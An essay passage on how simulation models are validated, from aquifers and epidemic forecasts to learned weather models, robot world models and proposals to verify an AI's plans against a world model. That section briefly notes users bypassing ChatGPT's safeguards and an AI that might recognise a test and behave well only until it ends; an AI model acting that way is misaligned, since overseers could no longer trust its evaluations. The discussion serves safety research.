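Some uses don't require the model to be right. A model can organise data or run part of an automatic system. The US Air Force had a program called DRIVE for scheduling repairs, which assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of data showed. The false assumption doesn't matter if the repairs go well, but managers have to judge DRIVE by real repairs, because a simulation based on the same assumption would be an unrealistically easy test.

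A bad model can also support an argument if the direction of its error is known. In the combat simulation JANUS, weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. If an exotic new weapon does badly even there, it would presumably do worse in a real war, so the army can reject it. If the weapon does well, the army learns too little to justify buying it, because the simulated conditions are unrealistically favorable.

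The other uses are to stimulate thought, illustrate an idea that someone is promoting, and train people. Hodges warns that a bad model gives insight only into its own assumptions. An analyst who gets a surprising result has to check whether the world behaves that way.

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) proposed *exploratory modelling* for cases where experiments can't show which model is right. He argued that analysts should run many plausible models and look for conclusions that hold in all of them, instead of building one large model and treating its output as a prediction.

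Suppose the hydrologist knows only that between 0.1 and 0.4 metres of water soak into the aquifer each year and that pores make up between 10 and 30 percent of it. She adjusts the transmissivity so that every model matches the water table. The contaminant then reaches the river after anything from 12 to 138 years, depending on the model. That range is nearly useless as a prediction, but she can still recommend a cleanup method that takes 8 years over one that takes 30, because the faster method finishes before the contaminant reaches the river in every model and the slower one only in some.

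Bankes treats sensitivity analysis, which analysts often leave to the end, as the main result. He also argues that adding detail doesn't make an untestable model more accurate. In his view, large simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions succeeded because people could check their predictions by experiment, and including every truck in a combat model doesn't make its predictions testable.

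The weakness is the choice of models. None of the hydrologist's models contains a crack in the rock. If a crack could carry the contaminant to the river in six months, the 8-year clean-up would be too slow. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) proposes validating the research strategy instead of the model, which means examining the set of models, how the analyst sampled from it, and the logic that leads to the conclusion. A reviewer who knows about rock might then ask about cracks. Reviewers may still overlook something, but a missing possibility is easier to notice in a list than in a million lines of code.

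*Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) suggests qualified labels for such models, for example "valid for exploratory analysis". The qualification is honest, but busy readers may remember only the word "valid".

### Forecasts that people react to

Models of epidemics look easier to validate than models of wars, because health authorities count deaths every week and forecasters can soon check their predictions. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) compared the accuracy of 27 models that had regularly predicted deaths with that of a naive baseline, which took the latest figure as its central forecast. Two-thirds of the models beat the baseline, and a forecast that combined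 many models was the most consistently accurate. But models that forecast 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large at that range as at one week.

This is strong evidence about forecasts a few weeks ahead, because the groups submitted them before anyone knew the outcomes. But the evidence soon stops applying, because an epidemic's structure changes whenever a new variant spreads or people alter their behaviour. A third of the models also didn't improve on a forecast that required no understanding of disease.

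People also differ from groundwater in that they can hear the forecast. Suppose that without any warning, an epidemic would peak at 1,000 hospital admissions a day. The government publishes a forecast, and for every admission in it, people cut their contacts enough to prevent 0.6 of an admission:

actual peak = 1,000 − 0.6 × published forecast

If the government publishes the forecast peak of 1,000, people react and the actual peak is 400. The forecast was right about what would have happened had it not been published, and it may have saved many lives, but anyone who scores it against the data will record a large error. They can't easily excuse that error, because a forecaster with a bad model could also claim that people had reacted.

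Forecasters can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. If the government forecasts a peak of 625 admissions, people prevent 375 and the peak is 625. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people respond to it. But to find the number, the forecaster needs to know how strongly people will react. If they are tired of restrictions and prevent only 0.3 admissions for each one in the forecast, the peak after publishing 625 will be about 810.

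A policy can also change the regularity it was based on. For example, a shop might hold one sale a year that raises that month's sales by 40 percent. The owner fits a model to ten years of data and decides to hold a sale every month. Customers soon stop buying at full price, and the 40 percent increase disappears. The model may have been accurate for those ten years because customers expected sales to be rare, but the new policy changed that expectation. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976).

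In Hodges and Dewar's terms, the structure was constant only as long as nobody used the model. An economist can try to model how customers form expectations, hoping that this is more stable, but she needs evidence for that too. A trial would be more convincing. If the owner has 20 shops, he can hold monthly sales in ten of them for a year and see what happens. Governments can do the same with some policies, but they can't easily try an interest rate in half of a country. Plans that depend on how people respond have the same difficulty.

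### Language models as stand-ins for people

One response is to simulate the people themselves. The National Academies' *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) concluded that researchers were a long way from a general-purpose model of human thinking that they could use in any military simulation. Large language models have made it easy to produce something that looks like one, because a researcher can describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person would.

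*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) compared simulations of 1,052 Americans with the people themselves. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 percent of their own answers. To account for this inconsistency, the researchers measured accuracy as the ratio of the two figures, 0.85.

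A simulator can get a score like this with little information about individuals. Suppose 80 of 100 people would answer yes to a question, and they repeat their answers 90 percent of the time. A program that always answers yes is right for 80 people and scores 0.89, although it doesn't distinguish between any of them. Park and colleagues partly guarded against this by building other agents from demographic details alone. Those agents scored 0.71, so the interviews did add information.

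A later test was less encouraging. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, built simulated versions of real people from their answers to many earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relationship. The twins also varied less than the people did. Correlation is a harder test than the share of matching answers, because always giving the most popular answer can produce many matches but no correlation. The new studies also went beyond the questions used to build the twins, which is closer to how people would want to use them.

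Simulating a society adds another difficulty, because the agents influence each other and small errors in each of them could add up. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed such simulations in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* and found that many studies relied on subjective judgements of whether the agents' behaviour was believable. This is weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing and can produce a believable conversation that the people being simulated would never have had. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the old problems of social simulation worse, partly because it is hard to see why an agent did what it did.

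Researchers can avoid relying on the simulated people entirely by asking some real ones as well. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose combining the two in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. Suppose a pollster asks 500 real people about a policy and 52 percent support it. Among their simulated twins, support is 58 percent, and in a very large simulated sample of the whole population it is 60 percent. The twins suggest that the 500 people are slightly less supportive than the population, so the pollster adjusts the real result upwards:

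estimate = 52 + w × (60 − 58)

The weight w depends on how strongly the twins' answers correlate with the real people's. If the correlation is 0.2 and both groups' answers vary equally, the best weight is 0.2 and the estimate is 52.4 percent. With a correlation r, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − r², so at 0.2 the 500 real people and all the simulated ones together are only about as informative as 521 real people. At a correlation of 0.8, they would be as informative as about 1,390.

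This method protects the pollster from a bad simulator, because a useless one gets a weight near zero. But it needs answers from real people to the same question. If they haven't yet experienced a policy, the pollster can only ask them to imagine it, and what they say they would do may differ from what they do.

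## Can simulators learned from data meet the same standards?

The language models that stood in for survey respondents are *learned simulators*, because developers fitted their behaviour to data by machine learning instead of deriving it from written equations. Other learned simulators forecast the weather, estimate the airflow around a wing, or generate the video that a robot's camera would record if its arm moved left. Most are neural networks, programs with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's output fits the data.

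Anyone who read the analyst's equation for the heated metal part could see that she had assumed constant conductivity. A neural network trained on measurements from thousands of heated parts might correctly predict 800 K at 200 kilowatts per square metre, where the equation gives 750 K, but nobody could inspect the network and find the assumption that will fail at 300 kilowatts per square metre.

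### Copying a code or copying the world

A learned simulator is easiest to check when it imitates a program that engineers already trust. NASA distinguishes computational surrogates, which developers train on a simulation's inputs and outputs, from empirical surrogates, which they train on observations. The error of a computational surrogate splits into two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − code) + (code − reality)

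If a surrogate of the flat-slab program gives 752 K at 200 kilowatts, the first part is +2 K and the second is −50 K. The analyst can measure the first part wherever she has enough computing time to run the program, even in conditions that no laboratory could reproduce. She needs ordinary validation to estimate the second part.

A model learned directly from observations doesn't inherit the code's mistakes. But its error can't be split in this way, so the analyst can measure it only where she has observations.

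Even for surrogates, there is no settled way to show credibility, as Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) noted in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*. They trained a neural network to replace a simulation of air flowing over a standard wing section. In a related study, Kirsch kept several simulated points out of the training data and used them to estimate the surrogate's error. That is a sensible minimum, and an analyst can go further by running the original simulation at more points where she suspects the surrogate is least accurate.

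She can also use the surrogate where its errors do little damage. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a learned weather model with a physics-based climate model. The learned model helps identify which of the climate model's runs seem to be heading for an extreme heatwave, and those runs get more computing time. A wrong prediction wastes computing time, but the climate model still produces the heatwaves in the results.

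### Verification without an exact solution

A trained network has equations of a sort, a very long list of multiplications and additions that a computer carries out almost perfectly, so verifying the arithmetic achieves little. The analyst needs to know whether training found good weights and how much the predictions would change with more data or a bigger network.

For a grid-based code, theory predicts how fast the error should shrink as the grid is refined. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that comparable theory exists for polynomial chaos, Gaussian processes and a few other methods, but not for most neural networks.

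Suppose an analyst trains a network on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples and gets average errors of 8, 4 and 2 K on cases kept out of training. The error seems to shrink like 1/√N, as in Monte Carlo sampling, so 64,000 examples should give 1 K, but she gets 1.9 K. In a grid code, she would suspect a bug. A bug could also be the cause in a network, but so could training that settled on weights no small change improves, a network that is too small, or data that are too noisy. Richardson extrapolation is unreliable here because she doesn't know which of these is the cause.

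Jakeman and colleagues recommend running convergence tests anyway, and repeating the training with different samples of data and different random starting weights. If five trainings predicted 741, 744, 748, 752 and 760 K for the same part, chance alone would account for a 19 K spread, a large share of a 30 K safety margin. Close agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since networks trained on the same data share its errors.

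They also recommend a test that resembles the method of manufactured solutions. The analyst sets a network's weights at random and treats its outputs as the truth. She trains a second network on data generated by the first, then compares the two networks' predictions on new inputs. If the second network can't reproduce the first one's predictions, something is wrong with the training program or its settings. The test can't assess the quality of the real data.

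### Which data count as independent?

Machine-learning engineers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the weights to a training set, use a validation set to choose settings such as the size of the network, and keep a test set for the final evaluation. Simulation engineers would call the second step calibration, not validation, because the data influence the model.

The final test is often weak too. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data mainly shows how well the network interpolates, and may not even show that if the sets overlap. If a developer splits hourly weather records at random, for example, the record for 3 p.m. one day may land in the test set while those for 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. are in the training set. A network could then score well by remembering that afternoon. Splitting the records by year mostly avoids this.

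A test set becomes less reliable when a team repeatedly uses it to choose between models. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a model on the same 100 cases, and each version's true accuracy is 70 percent. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will typically be about 81 percent. A team that selects that version and publishes its score has used the test set for calibration.

Jakeman and colleagues illustrate a cleaner arrangement with the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The full equations for flowing ice are slow to solve, so modellers use a simplified version and train a network to imitate the simplified program. They then calibrate the model by fixing the network's weights and adjusting one of its inputs, the friction under the ice, until the output matches measured surface speeds. To validate the model, they check whether it predicts how fast the grounding line, where the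 ice begins to float, has been moving in recent years. They use it to predict how much ice will be left in 2100 only after that check.

In that arrangement, an analyst can tell which errors come from the network by comparing it with the simplified program. In a model learned entirely from observations, training and calibration merge into one step, and developers are tempted to use every measurement they have. If they do, the next independent data may have to come from future observations or from an experiment that still needs funding.

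### A domain with a million dimensions

The team could describe the metal part's validation domain with one range, from 40 to 100 kilowatts. This gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each input varies independently, and a condition counts as ordinary if every input lies in the middle 90 percent of its distribution. With two inputs, 81 percent of new conditions are ordinary. With 50 inputs, the share is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so nearly every new case is unusual in some respect. A small colour photograph has more than 100,000 inputs, and most of their variation is irrelevant to any decision.

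Developers therefore have to describe the domain with a few quantities they think matter. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) did this for StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. The researchers described each storm by its duration and peak intensity, drew a boundary separating the most extreme combinations from the rest, and excluded all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each excluded storm from its initial rainfall, without being given the storm's duration or peak intensity.

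This makes it possible to test for extrapolation, but only in the two chosen quantities. For a car's cameras, the description might be "dry roads in daylight", which includes low winter sun that the training data may not contain. A network's own error bars are an unreliable warning of extrapolation because they can stay too narrow outside the range of the training data.

### What the standards now ask for

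The 16 recommendations from Jakeman and colleagues keep most of the existing framework, from stating the intended use to quantifying the uncertainty. Modellers should also document where the data came from, how they cleaned it, how they chose the network's settings, and how much the results depend on random choices in training. They should compare the network with alternatives, because a simple polynomial might do as well.

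Learned models also have sampling error, which comes from training on a finite and possibly noisy set of examples, and optimisation error, which comes from weights that aren't the best available. Analysts have to carry both through to the prediction along with the usual uncertainties. Jakeman and colleagues warn that a single built-in error estimate, such as the one a Gaussian process provides, is usually not enough. They see progress on extrapolation for hybrids that place a learned component inside reliable equations, but say that estimating model-form error in purely learned models still needs significant research. This gap is serious because model-form error made the flat-slab model unsafe.

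NASA's handbook of February 2026 applies the agency's simulation standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. Chatbots and note-taking programs mostly fall outside it. For the rest, an engineer should be able to explain where the training data came from, and should test the model on validation data that are independent of them. NASA suggests looking for four kinds of evidence about the data:

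- There are enough of them to fit every parameter with the confidence the use requires.
- They include off-nominal conditions, such as a failed cooling pump, as well as normal operation.
- Somebody has looked for coincidental patterns that the model might have picked up.
- They aren't so clean that the model can't cope with noisy inputs.

The last three are good advice, but the first is hard to apply literally to a large neural network. One can often swap two groups of weights without changing any prediction, so individual weights have no single correct value for the data to determine. Testing how well the data determine the predictions would make more sense.

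Engineers may also be unable to see a model's training data. NASA notes that many commercial AI models are closed, and that even "open" ones are often released with their weights but without that data. Engineers then can't show that their validation cases were absent from training. According to the handbook, this may make the model difficult or impossible to evaluate. They can partly solve this by running new experiments after the developer has finished training, if the use is important enough to justify the cost.

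None of the 11 documents in ASME's March 2026 portfolio is specifically about machine learning, although its guide to choosing simulation software also covers programs built on empirical data. ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, was due to meet at the society's 2026 symposium in May. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, the subcommittee's chair, Kaizer, describes a shift in its priorities towards a credibility framework for such models.

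Kaizer, who reviews reactor simulations for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objects that existing frameworks depend on experience and expert judgement, and so may miss new kinds of error. He proposes starting from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and asking whether there is reasonable evidence for each. He would treat a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people have knowledge beyond the current data. One advantage is that developers of learned models couldn't argue for easier rules. This view also explains what learned models lack. For example, conservation of energy summarises a vast number of observations of other systems, which a network trained only on metal parts lacks.

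Car makers are at a similar stage. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes general methods but contains no mandatory requirements.

### Weather models and the missing hurricanes

Learned weather models have the strongest record of any learned simulators, because forecasters can compare them with the weather every day. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines old observations with a physics-based model, so these networks are partly surrogates for that model. They also inherit ERA5's flaws, such as its grid spacing of about 30 kilometres, which blurs the strongest winds near the centre of a hurricane.

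Their average skill is excellent. Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that their model GenCast, trained on weather up to 2018, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length in 2019. Both systems produce many possible forecasts, and the researchers scored them with the *continuous ranked probability score*:

score = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

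Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value below x, and H(x) is 0 below the value that occurred and 1 above it. A lower score is better. The score resembles the area validation metric, but it squares the differences between F and H. ECMWF has run a learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

A model's average accuracy over a year of mostly ordinary weather can hide failures in forecasting deadly weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training several versions of FourCastNet, including one on the full weather record and one on a record without cyclones of Category 3 or above. Both forecast global weather about equally well, but the second couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class, so it had failed to extrapolate from weaker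 ones.

The model did better when the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin. It kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. The same group found a similar effect in Dubai's rainstorm of April 2024, which brought about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region. The learned model GraphCast forecast the storm eight days ahead, which the researchers attributed to comparable storms in other parts of the world. The model's validation domain may therefore include a record for Dubai, though it would not include a global record.

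Physics-based models still had an advantage in forecasting weather that broke local records. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) compared ECMWF's main physics-based forecast with several learned models, including GraphCast. The learned models made larger errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. They tended to predict weather that was too mild, and the further an event went beyond the old record, the larger the error.

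This is partly because developers trained many early models to minimise the average squared error. The best single forecast by that measure is the average outcome. If a storm has a 90 percent chance of winds of 150 kilometres per hour and a 10 percent chance of 250, the best forecast is 160, which will be wrong either way and doesn't show that winds could reach 250. Jakeman and colleagues suggest training on a different error measure when large events matter. Newer models such as GenCast instead generate many possible outcomes, some of which can be extreme.

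These newer models provide the developers' best evidence. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast and two other probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two adapted for operational forecasting improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. If they worked only in calm weather, the improvement should have been smaller near cyclones. But the result doesn't refute the experiment with the missing hurricanes, since models trained on old strong storms can do well on new ones.

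The source of the training data still mattered. Developers had fine-tuned the two operational models on the starting conditions of ECMWF's higher-resolution forecast, but the models still produced a spread of storm intensities close to that in ERA5.

*TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, shows that a model may deserve trust for one quantity of interest but not another. At most forecast lengths, all the models it tested, both learned and physics-based, clearly beat simple baselines at predicting a cyclone's track. But most had little or no ability to predict rapid intensification, when a storm strengthens dramatically within about a day. The exceptions were a model built for extreme events and some general models whose output had been statistically corrected.

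### Robots that practise in generated video

A *world model* predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. In robotics, it typically takes a camera image and a planned movement and generates a video of the predicted result. Developers can use it to test a robot's control program, called a policy, without using a real robot or risking damage to objects around it.

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) checked their world model by running the same policies in its generated video and on real robots. They found that it ranked the policies correctly but underestimated their success when the actions resembled those in the training data and overestimated it when the actions were unfamiliar. Overestimation is the more dangerous error because it inflates a robot's apparent performance where the model has the least evidence for its predictions.

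The most extensive evidence in favour comes from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted a video generator and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The trials covered eight versions of the team's policy and five tasks. The adapted generator predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, and helped the team find unsafe behaviour.

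This is useful evidence for a developer choosing which version to work on next, but much less useful for deciding whether a robot is safe. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 60 and 40 percent of the time in reality, and 50, 40 and 30 percent in the world model. The correlation is 1, although the simulated rate for the best policy is 30 points too low, and it could just as easily be 1 if the simulated rate were too high.

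Predictions of rare failures are even harder to validate. If a robot completed 1,600 real trials without a dangerous failure, its true rate of dangerous failures could still be as high as 1 in 530, at 95 percent confidence. A world model could run millions of trials, but they would count as evidence only if someone had shown that the model predicts rare failures accurately, and 1,600 real trials would contain very few such failures to check it against.

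In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief from July 2026, Zhang, Wald and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Older video benchmarks score visual quality and smoothness. Newer ones test whether generated scenes follow everyday physics, or whether a model is useful for training and testing robots. But leading models still break basic physical rules, and a high score can hide this.

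The brief also warns of a "visual plausibility trap". A generated fire can look right while spreading in a physically impossible way, and viewers can't easily tell. Errors in older simulations are often visible, such as a temperature that oscillates from one grid point to the next. Some world models also have visible faults. When Google DeepMind released Genie 3 in 2025, its scenes stayed consistent for only a few minutes before objects shifted or vanished. As developers remove such faults, viewers lose a warning sign, even though the physics may be no more accurate.

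The risk grows when developers use one world model both to train a system and to test it. The brief gives the example of a car that learns to drive too fast in rain because the model understates skidding. Some simple mechanics shows how that could happen. A car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of

v² / (2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. Suppose the real value of μ in rain is 0.4, but the world model behaves as if it were 0.7. If the car can see 50 metres ahead, it learns that it can safely drive at 94 kilometres per hour. It then passes every test in the world model, because it always stops within 50 metres. On a real wet road it would need 87 metres. More simulated tests wouldn't reveal the error, but a few braking tests on wet tarmac would.

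### Rules for the use or for the model?

Zhang and colleagues divide world models into renderers, which produce images; simulators, which represent how things behave; and planners, which choose actions. They advise against basing regulation on these classes because the boundaries are already blurring and companies could game or outgrow any threshold tied to one class. The researchers would instead match safeguards to how and where people use a system, with the strictest for safety-critical simulation and action in the physical world. Until better measurements are available, existing safety rules should continue to require rigorous field tests.

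NASA and the FDA already base the amount of validation a model needs roughly on how it will be used, and this approach also suits world models. A world model that generates film scenery needs no validation, but the same model needs a great deal if a city uses it to plan evacuations. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* contains questions for deployers based on this idea, such as where the representation stops being reliable and who can halt the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate.

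The brief comes from an institute that has received money from Nvidia and Google, and one of its authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs a company that builds world models. Such companies would probably benefit from rules on how models are used rather than on the models themselves. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and the finding about benchmarks does little to help sell world models for safety-critical work.

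The proposal has a practical weakness. A transport agency that buys a driverless shuttle is responsible for its use, but the manufacturer holds the training data and often the only suitable simulator. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agency may be unable to tell a robust vehicle from one that does well only in conditions the manufacturer selected. They want independent evaluators who choose the test conditions, and they want agencies to be able to inspect the simulator. An agency can write both demands into the purchase contract, while it can still buy another shuttle.

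## Could a simulator of an AI's plans ever meet the standards?

An agency that buys a driverless shuttle can road-test it before anyone boards. Some researchers would use simulation for a harder task. They would let a powerful AI propose plans, use a *plan simulator* to predict what would happen if people carried out each one, and act only on plans whose predicted consequences are acceptable.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs that each have three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and might require the chance of a blackout to stay below 1 in 10,000. The verifier checks whether the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check. The strongest evidence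 is a proof that the specification holds in every situation the model allows. Weaker forms are an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time.

They argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable AI might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. As a precedent for relying on theory, they cite bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, they note, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. That is a fair argument for theory, but bridge builders could also check their theory against steel samples and thousands of standing bridges.

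A verifier's proof shows only what follows from the world model. Someone still has to validate the model, and most of the dispute about the proposal is over whether anyone can.

### A range instead of a forecast

Defenders of the proposal accept that no model matches the world exactly, but argue that a model only needs to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that the range of outcomes it allows always includes what really happens. Such a model can give probabilities for some quantities and only limits for others, much like a probability box.

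Suppose an AI manages a fictitious reservoir whose dam overflows at 8 metres. The gauge reads 6.0 metres and could be off by 0.2 either way. The AI proposes to keep the gates shut for four hours, to save water for generating electricity in the evening. Hydrologists can't predict the river exactly, but they are confident that it will raise the level by between 0.2 and 0.5 metres an hour. The model's range after four hours is therefore

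lowest level = 5.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.6 m

highest level = 6.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 8.2 m

The top of the range is above 8 metres, so the verifier rejects the plan. It would accept a three-hour plan, because the level could then reach at most 7.7 metres. Nobody had to forecast the river, and the answer is correct wherever the true level falls within the range.

The verifier also rejects plans that would have been safe. If every value within both sets of limits were equally likely, the four-hour plan would overflow the dam only about 4 percent of the time. In the other 96 percent of cases, rejecting it would waste water, although the operators couldn't have known which cases those were. Rejecting the plan is still reasonable, because a 4 percent chance of overflowing a dam is far too high.

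The other danger is that the limits are wrong. If a cloudburst raises the level by 0.7 metres an hour, the approved three-hour plan takes it from 6.0 to 8.1 metres and the dam overflows, even though the proof contains no mistake. The hydrologists could raise their upper limit to 0.7, but the longest plan they could then approve would last about two and a half hours, or less than two with a limit of 1 metre an hour. A model that allowed for any amount of rain would be sound, but the verifier would never approve a plan.

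### Who checks the limits?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit". He would still need to be convinced that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

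His main example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Defenders reply that a machine could instead check only whether any protein encoded in a viral sequence could help the virus enter a human cell. A machine that refused every such sequence would also refuse some useful gene therapies, which is the same kind of drawback as the wasted water.

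This reply is only partly convincing, because a range that covers every way for a virus to enter a cell leaves out other ways for DNA to hurt someone. For example, a model that is sound for infection might miss the harm from a sequence that bacteria use to produce a toxin.

Other critics stress the difference between proving something about a program and proving something about the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. A proof may also fail to describe the actual machine, which could have a hidden defect or a swapped part. The proposal's supporters recognise this difficulty. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann writes that people who receive a proof need good reason to trust that it concerns the system in front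 of them.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers and talks suggest. Defenders concede that the approach works best where scientists understand the system well and its behaviour isn't chaotic. They don't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people will do. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be one part of safety research. The two sides mainly disagree about how much valuable work lies in the suitable domains, and about whether a result that depends on the model can honestly be called "guaranteed".

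The approach has one clear advantage over an informal judgement that a plan is safe, because it makes people state their assumptions. The hydrologists had to write down a figure of 0.5 metres an hour, so anyone with better rainfall records can dispute it.

### A change of course at ARIA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme on these ideas since 2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

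By May 2026, the programme was quite different. ARIA had intended to spend £18 million on a team that would train specialised AI to build the models and proofs. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the competition shortly before applications closed because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went instead to software tools that let AI agents write formal models and proofs and let people audit them.

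Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American project had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, including when the software ran on a helicopter that carries a crew. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

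This is a sensible place to start, because a program's code is available in full, unlike a river's behaviour. But it doesn't yet amount to checking an AI's plans for the outside world. Ammann still hopes to reach industrial control and decision support, before or after the programme ends in late 2027, and lists power-grid dispatch as a possible application.

### Three plans on NASA's scales

NASA's scales can be used to compare plans that an AI might propose. NASA hasn't scored the three plans below. The scores given here are rough judgements based on its published levels, and another assessor could reasonably move most of them by one level. A high influence score means heavy reliance on the simulator, while high scores on the other two scales mean good evidence.

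| Plan | Consequence of an error | Influence | Validation | Use assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine change to a computer network's configuration | Significant | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| An hour of power-grid dispatch in ordinary weather | Catastrophic | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A year-long economic policy | Catastrophic | 5 | 1 | 1 |

For the network, engineers have plenty of evidence from similar changes and can run a second simulator, so the influence is 3. Trying the change on one router first would lower it to 2, because they would then have some data from the real network.

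Dispatch means deciding how much electricity each power station should generate. The laws that govern the flow of current are well established, and operators measure the real grid continuously. Most hours resemble thousands of others, though none exactly repeats an earlier one. An error could still black out hospitals, so under NASA's matrix the simulator is a clear candidate for the full standard. The scores apply only to ordinary conditions. In a record cold spell, or while failing power lines overload others, the use assessment might fall to 2 or 1, and there would be few measurements to validate the simulator against.

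For the economic policy, nobody has data on the same economy under the same policy, and comparison with a second model would count only if that model were itself credible. Economists can give good reasons for a model's structure, which earns a 1 for validation. A higher score would require successful predictions of important outcomes, but the policy may violate Hodges and Dewar's condition that the structure of the system stay constant.

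Ammann suggests that researchers may have to check macroeconomic models, and other scientific models with uncertain causes, for consistency instead of correctness. Such checks can find contradictions within a model or between a model and the evidence. They can't show that a policy is safe, because several consistent models can predict different outcomes for the same policy, as the three aquifer models did for the contaminant.

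### What happened when people checked the network simulators

For the network plan, engineers already use something very like the proposed design. Routers pass data through a network according to configuration files, and one bad line can cut off thousands of users. Google makes thousands of configuration changes a day to its long-distance network, according to *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

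Batfish, a widely used open-source program, predicts the effects of a change to a network's configuration before anyone makes it. It contains a hand-written model of how routers interpret their configurations. An engineer supplies a specification, for example that no data from office A may reach server B. The program works out where the routers would send every possible packet and reports any that break the rule. The model, the specification and the checker are the same three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

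*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how Batfish's developers validate its model. They build small laboratory networks, some with the recommended settings and some that deliberately depart from them. They record the resulting routes and connections, then check whether Batfish predicts the same ones. They can do the same with data from a customer's live network. They save every comparison and rerun the whole set daily, so they soon notice if a change to the program spoils an old result.

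They also compare two separate parts of Batfish, one that analyzes large sets of packets at once and one that traces single packets through the network. Disagreements between the two parts have exposed several mistakes, but the method can't reveal an error that both share.

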